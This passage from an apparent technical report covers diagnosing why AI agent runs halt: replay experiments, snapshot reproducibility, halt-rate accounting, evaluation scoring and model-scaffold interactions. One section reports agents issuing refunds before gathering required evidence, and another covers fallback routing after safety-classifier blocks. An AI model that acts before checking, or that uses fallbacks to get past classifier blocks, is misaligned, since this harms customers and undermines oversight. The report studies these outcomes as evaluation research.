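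Readers can do much better when they can investigate. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which decides whether a failure on a software benchmark came from the agent or from a defect in the task. This is close to deciding which layer caused a halt, because a defective task is outside the agent. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.929 on this question, and the best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox in which it could run code and tests, reached 0.833. Access to a sandbox didn't help every model equally, and weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task. In Yang and colleagues' test, the judge that read the whole log made the opposite mistake, so an operator can't assume that automatic readers always err in the same direction.

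In Harbor's audit, all four GAIA2 benchmark tasks that reached human review had the same fault in their adapter, the code that connects the benchmark to Harbor. The adapter never triggered the simulated events that the scoring program was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. Shi and colleagues found the fault by examining the tasks. The transcripts would have been little help, and someone with only those might have concluded that the agents were too slow.

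Agreement is worse when the distinctions are finer. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tests systems that store a coding agent's past experience and retrieve it later. Two judges had to name which of four stages had failed. Their kappas against labels that a script had computed from the logs were only 0.32 and 0.24, mostly because the boundary between two of the stages was vague. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), labels tied to evidence in the run were reliable for the broad category of a failure, but kappa for its exact cause was 0.33. An investigator who has only a transcript can therefore more safely conclude that "a tool or its connection failed" than name a particular component.

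### Repairing one link at a time

Yang and colleagues also tested their attributions by replay. They took failed runs from a benchmark they had built, repaired the links that had altered commands, and executed the recorded commands again. The replay succeeded for 137 of the 173 runs in which a command had been altered and for none of the 187 runs in which no command had been altered. This is good evidence that the repair affected only the fault it was meant to fix.

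Letting the model try again was much less informative. When Yang and colleagues applied the resampling method from Causal Agent Replay, at least one new attempt succeeded in 12 of the 67 failures where the command had been changed and in 29 of the 53 where it had not. A successful new attempt therefore did not indicate that the path had caused the failure, since success was more common when it hadn't.

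The data also include a real case of overdetermination. With one way of starting commands on Windows, two successive links altered the text, causing 69 failures. Repairing only the first link fixed 31 of them, repairing only the second fixed none, and repairing both fixed all 69. An investigator who repaired only the second link would have concluded it was harmless, although 38 failures needed both repairs.

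### Copies that agree with one another

These replays used recorded commands from the start of a run. Restoring an agent mid-run adds a problem, because the restored state may lack something the original had. A common check is to restore the state several times and compare the copies. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether this is enough.

The study used AgentCE-Bench, an environment whose tools can fail at random, and saved 24 states partway through its tasks. The tools failed 5 per cent of the time in one condition and 20 per cent in another. A fixed script, with no language model, continued from each state and retried failed calls. Each restored copy had the same hash, a short digital fingerprint, as the original snapshot.

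Five copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases at both failure rates, but they behaved differently from the live run in 9 cases at the lower rate and 20 at the higher rate.

The cause was the position in the random-number sequence. A starting value, called the seed, determines the whole sequence, and the environment takes the next number from it to decide whether a tool call fails. By the time Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a state, the live run had already used some of these numbers. The restored copies had the right seed but started again from the first number, so they all had the same tool failures, which differed from the live run's.

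Comparing the copies with each other could not reveal this fault, because they all had it. The hash could not reveal it either, because it covers only the snapshot's contents, which did not include the position in the random-number stream. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates. Rebuilding a state by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning also worked in all 24 cases, because it draws the same random numbers.

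The problem didn't show in the final scores either. The script retried until it succeeded, so the restored and live runs received the same grade in every case, even when different calls had failed. But those differences can determine whether a run halts. For example, if a scaffold stops after three failed calls in a row, the live run may halt where a restored copy continues.

The experiment shows that this fault can occur, but not how often it changes a real agent's behaviour, because it used no model. The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose their main figures after seeing the results of two versions, although the other version, which used one seed for all 24 states, diverged even more (18 and 24 cases).

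A snapshot can miss other things besides random numbers. In AppWorld, the environment with simulated apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a copy of the database files, but the program ignored it and kept using databases held in memory. No error message appeared, and they found the fault only by comparing the restored contents with the expected ones.

### Exact reproduction and matching halt rates

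Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who uses replays should report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. The reference must be either the live run or a separate reconstruction from the recorded actions. In their experiment, the certificates would have been 15 in 24 and 4 in 24 for the faulty snapshots, and 24 in 24 for the repaired ones. The 24 states were not a random sample, but even if they had been, 24 agreements would still be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 14 per cent.

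The kind of agreement an investigator needs depends on the claim. Claims about one particular sequence of events, such as "this run would have continued if its third tool call had not failed, with everything else the same", require exact reproduction. So do conclusions drawn from a single pair of replays, because any uncontrolled difference between the two could explain the result.

Matching halt rates are enough for a claim such as "from this state, removing the reminder makes a halt less likely". Individual replays may differ, as long as random events occur equally often in both arms. But the investigator should give each replay its own seed. If 20 replays all restart the random stream from the same point, the investigator will test the same pattern of early tool failures 20 times.

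Runs of a hosted model often can't be reproduced exactly. In the small test of identical requests mentioned earlier, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not rule out that the provider had ignored the seed, because no reply identified the system configuration that had produced it. Small differences also accumulate, because a changed reply leads to different actions, which change the next request. In their test, 52 of 56 regenerated calls no longer corresponded to a call in the original run.

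Proving that halt rates match is expensive too. Failing to find a difference isn't proof, so the investigator has to choose a margin $\delta$ in advance and show that the rates differ by less. If both true rates equal $p$, an 80 per cent chance of showing this at the usual 5 per cent level takes roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

replays in each arm. With a halt rate of 70 per cent and a margin of ten points, this is about 360.

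The original incident is a single run, so it rarely provides a rate for replays to match. The practical alternative is to compare restored snapshots with states rebuilt from the recorded actions.

### What changes between the run and the replay

Even a perfect snapshot covers only what the investigator controls. The provider, the network and the outside world keep changing after the original run.

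| Change | How it can mislead | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Inference at the provider varies between identical requests | One replay continues by chance, and the halt looks like a passing fault | Several unchanged replays |
| The provider updates the model without notice | The halt disappears, and the investigator credits an edit to the prompt | The model version in each response, and unchanged replays on the same day |
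| The provider updates a classifier, or sticky routing selects another model | A blocked request now gets an answer | Release notes, and a check of which model answered |
| The service is less busy | A halt that an overload caused does not recur | The original error codes, and replays at a similar time of day |
| A credential has expired | Every replay halts, and the halt looks reproducible | Comparing the new error with the original one |
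| A website, package or shared file has changed | The agent finds information that was missing before, or can't find what it used | Recorded tool results or a saved copy of the source |

Canale and Soulis point out that models behind a provider's API change over time, whereas users can keep an open-weight model unchanged on their own servers. An investigator whose agent uses a hosted model should therefore replay the run soon after the halt, before the model changes.

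Running the arms in random order protects the comparison between them from such drift, but it doesn't show whether conditions have changed since the original run. Suppose an agent halts on Monday, the provider relaxes a classifier on Wednesday, and on Thursday none of 20 unchanged replays halts. The original halt may have been a rare event, or the update may have removed its cause. More replays on Thursday can't distinguish these explanations, so the investigator has to rely on the original log and any record of the update.

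### A reporting standard and a cheaper minimum

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed standard has two main requirements, both for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history.

- The claim should come with an experiment on that failure. The investigator restores the state, removes or replaces the suspected cause, or attributes the same text to a different source, and lets the agent continue. Unless the replay is exact, this has to be repeated. An alternative is a diagnostic method that others have validated on representative failures with known causes, with its error rates reported.
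- Before interpreting the result, the investigator should report the replay certificate that the claim requires, measured on the environment and provider actually used. A control with a deliberate change should show that the check can detect a faulty restoration.

A claim without this evidence may still be true, but under the standard it would not count as verified by intervention. Much published work would not meet the standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list five works that already use interventions but don't report a measured certificate: DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay, Who&When Pro, and Min and colleagues' study of compaction. The standard is still a proposal, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own two measurements don't apply it in full either.

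Meeting the standard takes many continuations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed a study that would meet it, with 288 states, eight versions of the history and three continuations of each. Its main part alone requires 6,912 continuations, and they estimate that it could reliably detect only differences of about eight to ten percentage points or more. This is reasonable for research into why agents fail, but an operator with one stalled agent can't do anything comparable and may not have saved a snapshot.

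For ordinary incidents, a smaller investigation can still prevent the worst mistakes. If the stop signal identifies a limit or an expired credential that is easy to fix, the operator can fix it and see whether the agent continues. The operator should then report that the finding is based on the log and one fix.

If the model refused in text, an investigator can test its next reply without restoring an environment. The test takes about 40 short calls that resend the logged request, half unchanged and half with one edit, in random order on the same day. The investigator should check that the same model version answered.

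If the agent used tools, the investigator should rebuild the state from the recorded actions where possible. Before letting the agent continue, the investigator should repeat a few harmless calls from the log, such as reading a file or listing a directory, and compare the results with the recorded ones. Changing one file on purpose and repeating the check shows whether it can detect a difference. The check is much weaker than a full certificate and would not have caught the random-stream fault, but it can catch an expired login, a missing file or a database that was never restored.

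The report should give the counts, the date and any check the investigator did not do. For example: "On 6 October, the halt recurred in 14 of 20 unchanged replays and in 1 of 20 without the reminder. The same model version answered all 40 requests. We did not test whether the restored tools behave as they did in the original run."

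## Counting halts by layer across many runs

An operator with hundreds of halted runs usually wants to know which repair would prevent the most halts, while someone comparing agents wants to know how much halts have distorted the scores. Both need halt rates, which depend on how the investigator labels each halt and which runs the denominator includes.

### From single findings to rates

Each halt needs separate entries for its terminating layer and its causal layers, because only the terminating entries always sum to the number of halts. The causal entries can sum to more, because some halts have several causes, or to less, because some have no known cause.

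In an invented example, an operator gives an agent 200 tasks. The agent solves 60 and finishes 110 with a wrong result. Safety classifiers stop 20 runs, and infrastructure faults stop the other 10. The operator replays each halted run with one layer changed at a time.

| Terminating layer | Halts | Causal: system prompt | Causal: scaffold | Causal: provider's service | Causal layer undetermined |
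|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 20 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Provider's service | 10 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 20 | 7 | 6 |

The table has no causal column for the classifiers because the operator can't switch them off to test them. A count of the layers that ended runs shows that classifiers ended two thirds of the halted runs, but it doesn't show that 20 of the 30 could have continued if the scaffold had requested a fallback or retried for longer.

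The undetermined column shows how uncertain the other figures are. The scaffold contributed to at least 20 of the 30 halts (67 per cent) and at most 26 (87 per cent). Dropping the six undetermined halts would give a single figure of 83 per cent, but that would be reasonable only if they resembled the other halts. They often don't, because crashes and broken connections tend to leave the poorest logs.

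The denominator can change the conclusion too. Classifiers stopped 10 per cent of all runs and accounted for 67 per cent of halts. If the operator fixed every infrastructure fault, the classifiers' share of halts would rise to 100 per cent, even though they would still stop 10 per cent of runs. To track a layer over time, the operator should therefore use the share of started runs that the layer halts.

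Rates per request and rates per run also differ widely. If a classifier had an independent 1 per cent chance of blocking each request, a run of 40 requests would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one block. The true figure would probably be lower, because one flagged passage can cause many blocks in the same run.

Mistaken labels distort a rate even when there are many runs. Suppose a layer is responsible for a share $p$ of halts. A reader correctly recognises a share $s$ of those halts and wrongly blames the layer for a share $f$ of the others. The share that the reader reports is

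$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

In the test of altered commands by Yang and colleagues, the step-by-step judge had $s = 0.52$ and $f = 0.43$. If altered commands caused 10 per cent of an operator's failures, the share measured with this judge would be 44 per cent, and if they caused half, it would be 48 per cent. More runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. An operator who uses an automatic reader should estimate $s$ and $f$ on a sample of halts with known causes and correct the count. The correction is unreliable when $s$ and $f$ are as close as they are here.

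### What halts do to a score

Evaluation software must score each halt or leave it out, and it may treat different kinds of halt differently. In Inspect, as noted earlier, a run ended by a classifier block typically scores zero. When a run reaches a message limit, Inspect scores whatever output exists, which UK AISI's *Setting Limits* presumes will be judged incorrect. UK AISI's *Handling Errors*

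explains that Inspect treats a run that fails with an error as missing data unless the user chooses to score it. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes another case, in which the agent finishes but the grading model gives no verdict. That is a missing measurement, so it would be wrong to count it as a halt.

The choice matters in the invented example.

| Treatment of the 30 halts | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
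|---|---|---|---|
| Count all as failures | 60 / 200 | 30% | How many tasks did the whole system solve, with its classifiers and servers as they were? |
| Exclude only infrastructure halts | 60 / 190 | 31.6% | How did the system do when its infrastructure worked? |
| Exclude all halts | 60 / 170 | 35.3% | How often was the agent right when nothing stopped it? |
| Count all as successes | 90 / 200 | 45% | What is the most it could have scored without halts? |

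A customer deciding whether to use the agent needs the 30 per cent figure, because a halted task is left undone just as a failed one is. Someone studying the model's ability might prefer 35.3 per cent, but that figure describes only the 170 tasks that ran to the end. Applying it to all 200 assumes that the halted tasks were about as hard as the rest. This assumption is often doubtful, because classifiers mostly stop particular kinds of work, such as security, and longer runs are more likely to hit an infrastructure fault. Without the assumption, the results show only that the agent would have scored between 30 and 45 per cent if no tasks had been halted.

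That range can be too wide to rank two agents. A rival that never halts and solves 64 of the 200 tasks scores 32 per cent. It beats the first agent if halts count as failures and loses if they are excluded. The operator could narrow the range by repeating the ten runs that infrastructure stopped. If three succeed and none halts again, the range becomes 31.5 to 41.5 per cent. Repeating ordinary failures as well would give the agent extra attempts and inflate its score.

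#### Separating blocks from failures in Inspect

Inspect's fail-on-refusal option records a classifier block as an error instead of an ordinary zero. To collect all the blocks in an evaluation, the user also has to tell Inspect not to stop at the first error. According to UK AISI, enabling the option for a whole evaluation also applies it to models that grade the answers, so a grader's block can appear among the agent's errors unless the user exempts the grader. If the user also chooses to score errored runs, blocked runs count toward the average again, though each is still recorded as an error.

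Retries affect these counts. Inspect's built-in `react()` agent doesn't retry after a block by default, while its `deepagent()` retries up to three times and so fails only after four consecutive blocks in one step. Two agents can therefore be blocked by the same classifier equally often but halt a different number of times.

A fallback prevents the halt but creates a different counting problem, because part of the run's score then comes from another model's work. Inspect records how many requests a fallback model served in each run. This number can exceed the number of blocks, because sticky routing may send the next 30 requests to the fallback model after a single block, and Inspect counts them all. The operator should count the runs with at least one fallback request to find how many were affected, and report their scores separately.

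Counts by policy area are also incomplete. UK AISI says the category is available only when a response ended in a refusal. According to Anthropic's documentation, the fallback marker also includes the category. An operator who relies on Inspect's categories may therefore miss blocks that a run recovered from.

#### When missing runs cluster

An overall rate can hide a large problem in one group of runs. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents gather the necessary evidence before they act, for example by checking that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. In one of its control experiments, infrastructure failures left 194 of 1,980 planned runs (9.8 per cent) without a score.

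Qwen3.8-Flash accounted for 184 of those missing runs, which were 46 per cent of all its runs. Under each of its two scaffolds, only one of 33 base tasks had all the results needed for the comparison, so Lin and colleagues reported no accuracy figure for that model. Excluding the missing runs without reporting how they were distributed would have hidden this gap. Each agent's result should therefore be reported with its coverage, the share of planned runs that received a score.

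### Crossing models with scaffolds

Counts by layer suggest that each layer has its own halt rate, but the rate may depend on the combination of layers. Zhang and colleagues, whose audit of Kimi K2.7 appeared earlier, ran four scaffolds with four models on six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task. Two of the benchmarks included only three of the models. The experiment produced 52,168 runs, including those from two additional fixed pairings and a stress test.

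Their valid completion rate (VCR) is the share of attempts that reach valid completion. For a set of tasks $\mathcal T$ with $R$ attempts at each,

$$\mathrm{VCR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|R}\sum_{i\in\mathcal T}\sum_{r=1}^{R}N_{i,r}V_{i,r},$$

where $N_{i,r}$ is 1 if attempt $r$ at task $i$ ended normally and $V_{i,r}$ is 1 if it returned a result that can be scored. Both are otherwise 0.

The remaining attempts either ended abnormally, for example in a timeout or a crash, or were failed handoffs, meaning they ended normally without a usable result. DeepAgents had nearly ten times as many abnormal endings as failed handoffs. Codex CLI had about as many of one as the other overall, but on AgentSkillOS, where agents have to produce files, 11 per cent of its attempts ended abnormally and 32 per cent were failed handoffs. Abnormal endings are a reason to examine timeouts and error recovery, and failed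 handoffs are a reason to examine how the agent finishes and submits its work.

Subtracting VCR from 100% does not give the halt rate. ClawMark counts any run that ends normally with a valid score as a valid completion, so a run in which the agent declined the task could qualify. Conversely, in 25 runs on SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, the agent solved the problem before the run ended abnormally. Those runs are not halts in the sense used here, because the agent had finished the work.

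Whether an evaluator counts runs that finish a patch but end in an error can change a ranking. With the model MiniMax M3, DeepAgents solved 31.1 per cent of attempts on SWE-bench-45 and Codex CLI solved 30.6 per cent. If only valid completions count, DeepAgents falls to 25.6 per cent and Codex CLI stays at 30.6. An operator whose software discards the work of any run that ends in an error should use the lower DeepAgents figure. The higher one is appropriate for a user who can still collect the finished patch.

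#### Interaction residuals

The table gives VCRs as percentages for the three models that appear in all six benchmarks. LOCA-Bench tests models on long tasks with many tools and a lot of context.

| Benchmark and model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45: MiniMax M3 | 47.8 | 95.0 | 87.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| SWE-bench-45: Kimi K2.7 | 25.6 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 39.4 | 64.0 |
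| SWE-bench-45: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 80.6 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 98.3 | 90.0 |
| SWE-bench-45: mean | 51.3 | 93.0 | 91.9 | 69.4 | 76.4 |
| LOCA-Bench: MiniMax M3 | 32.3 | 97.3 | 39.7 | 98.0 | 66.8 |
| LOCA-Bench: Kimi K2.7 | 16.3 | 60.0 | 48.0 | 98.0 | 55.6 |
| LOCA-Bench: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 76.0 | 99.7 | 80.3 | 99.3 | 88.8 |
| LOCA-Bench: mean | 41.6 | 85.7 | 56.0 | 98.4 | 70.4 |

If models and scaffolds acted separately, one could predict each pair's rate by adding the model's mean to the scaffold's mean and subtracting the overall mean. The interaction residual is the difference between the actual rate and this prediction:

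$$\Delta_{m,h}=v_{m,h}-v_{m,\cdot}-v_{\cdot,h}+v_{\cdot,\cdot}.$$

Here $v_{m,h}$ is the VCR of model $m$ with scaffold $h$, and a dot marks an average over models or scaffolds. The earlier calculation for the malware reminder compared two texts and two models. This one extends it to a larger grid of models and scaffolds.

For Kimi with Codex CLI on SWE-bench-45, the predicted rate is $64.0+69.4-76.4=57.0$. The actual rate is 39.4, so the residual is −17.6 points. Neither the model nor the scaffold fails consistently on these tasks, since Kimi reaches 95 per cent or more with two other scaffolds and Qwen reaches 98.3 per cent with Codex CLI. The low rate is therefore largely due to the pairing. Kimi used only about a tenth as many tokens with Codex CLI as with OpenCode, which suggests that many of its runs stopped early, though token counts can't show why.

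On LOCA-Bench, the prediction for the same pair is $55.6+98.4-70.4=83.6$, the actual rate is 98.0, and the residual is +14.4. This is weaker evidence of a special fit, because all three models reach at least 98 per cent with Codex CLI. Kimi's residual is high mainly because Kimi does badly with the other scaffolds, which lowers its mean. Most of those failures looked like timeouts. In 300 attempts per scaffold, there were 235 such failures with DeepAgents, 154 with Pi CLI, 120 with OpenCode and none with Codex CLI.

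The residual for Kimi with Codex CLI averages only +0.1 over the six benchmarks because the positive and negative values cancel, so an operator who looked only at the average would miss both effects. The residuals also depend on which models are in the grid. Adding DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview changes the two residuals to −19.7 and +21.2, although Kimi's own runs stay the same. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the residuals on individual benchmarks.

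#### The same score with different endings

Changing the scaffold can also affect how runs fail without much changing how many fail. Lin and colleagues paired each of five models with two scaffolds, one associated with the model's family and a common one built in Inspect. On 131 single-action cases, GLM-5.2 failed about as often with both.

| Outcome for GLM-5.2 (share of cases) | ZCode | Common scaffold |
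|---|---|---|
| Acted before gathering the required evidence | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Ended without acting | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| All failures | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The scaffold hardly changed the success score, but in refund tasks, many more runs would end with nothing done and fewer refunds would be issued without proper checks. These figures don't show which layer ended each run. Some of the runs without an action may have hit a time or query limit, so they shouldn't all be counted as the model giving up.

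Ending without an action is sometimes correct. In 175 other cases in the benchmark, the agent should investigate and then leave everything as it is. An operator who counts every run without an action as a halt would count correct decisions in these cases as halts.

### Disclosing the scaffold

A score or halt rate reported with only the model's name leaves out part of what produced it. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the crossed experiment, argue that such scores can't support comparisons between models on long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, another bug-fixing benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another under a standard scaffold. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

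This comparison uses one model and leaderboard results, so it can't show how much scaffolds matter in general. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview is a partial counterexample from the crossed experiment, because its average VCR on four benchmarks varied by only 2.7 points across the four scaffolds. But its success rate on LOCA-Bench ranged from 20.7 to 50.7 per cent, so the choice of scaffold can change how often a model's runs succeed even when it hardly affects whether they end cleanly.

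Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two kinds of comparison. Evaluators can run every model under one named scaffold, which takes fewer runs but gives a ranking that holds only for that scaffold. Or they can vary both models and scaffolds, which also reveals effects specific to a model-scaffold pairing. A single standard scaffold may suit some models better than others. Naming the scaffold doesn't remove that advantage, but it lets readers see which scaffold the ranking depends on.

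For halts, the name of the scaffold is too little, because its settings determine many of the endings. A published score should come with:

- the scaffold's version, its limits on cycles, time and tokens, and its retry rules;
- whether fallback was on, and how many runs used it;
- the number of halts by terminating layer, including those left undetermined;
- the number of runs planned, started and scored, and how the score treats halts.

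UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends storing the exit reason and configuration version with each run, which makes most of this easy to compile later. The version matters because updates can change the counts. For instance, UK AISI's release notes for Inspect include a fix to stop a group of errors from hiding a fatal tool error or a limit. Even careful studies can omit a version number. *When Agents Fail* lists version numbers for DeepAgents, OpenCode and Pi CLI but not for Codex CLI.

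### From a rate back to a single run

A crossed experiment can put bounds on how many failures a different scaffold would have prevented. On SWE-bench-45, about 61 of every 100 Kimi attempts fail to reach valid completion with Codex CLI, compared with 5 with OpenCode. At most 5 of those 61 could also have failed with OpenCode, so at least 56 (92 per cent) would have completed. An investigator who knows only that a run was one of these failures can reasonably suspect that changing the scaffold would have helped.

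The limits are much wider when the failure rates are closer. With MiniMax M3 on LOCA-Bench, about 68 of every 100 attempts fail with DeepAgents and 60 with Pi CLI. By the same reasoning, Pi CLI would have prevented at least 8 of the 68 failures, and at most 40, because only 40 in 100 attempts complete with it. The share of DeepAgents failures that Pi CLI would have prevented is therefore between roughly 11 and 59 per cent, even before allowing for sampling error.

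Neither calculation identifies which runs would have continued. Each replaces the whole scaffold, including its prompt, tools, retries and limits, so it can't show which of these stopped a run. The rates apply to these tasks and settings, but an operator's halted run may involve a different repository, a newer version or an expired credential. An investigator can use the rates to decide which layer to test first, but still needs the halted run's log, and usually a replay, to find out what stopped it.
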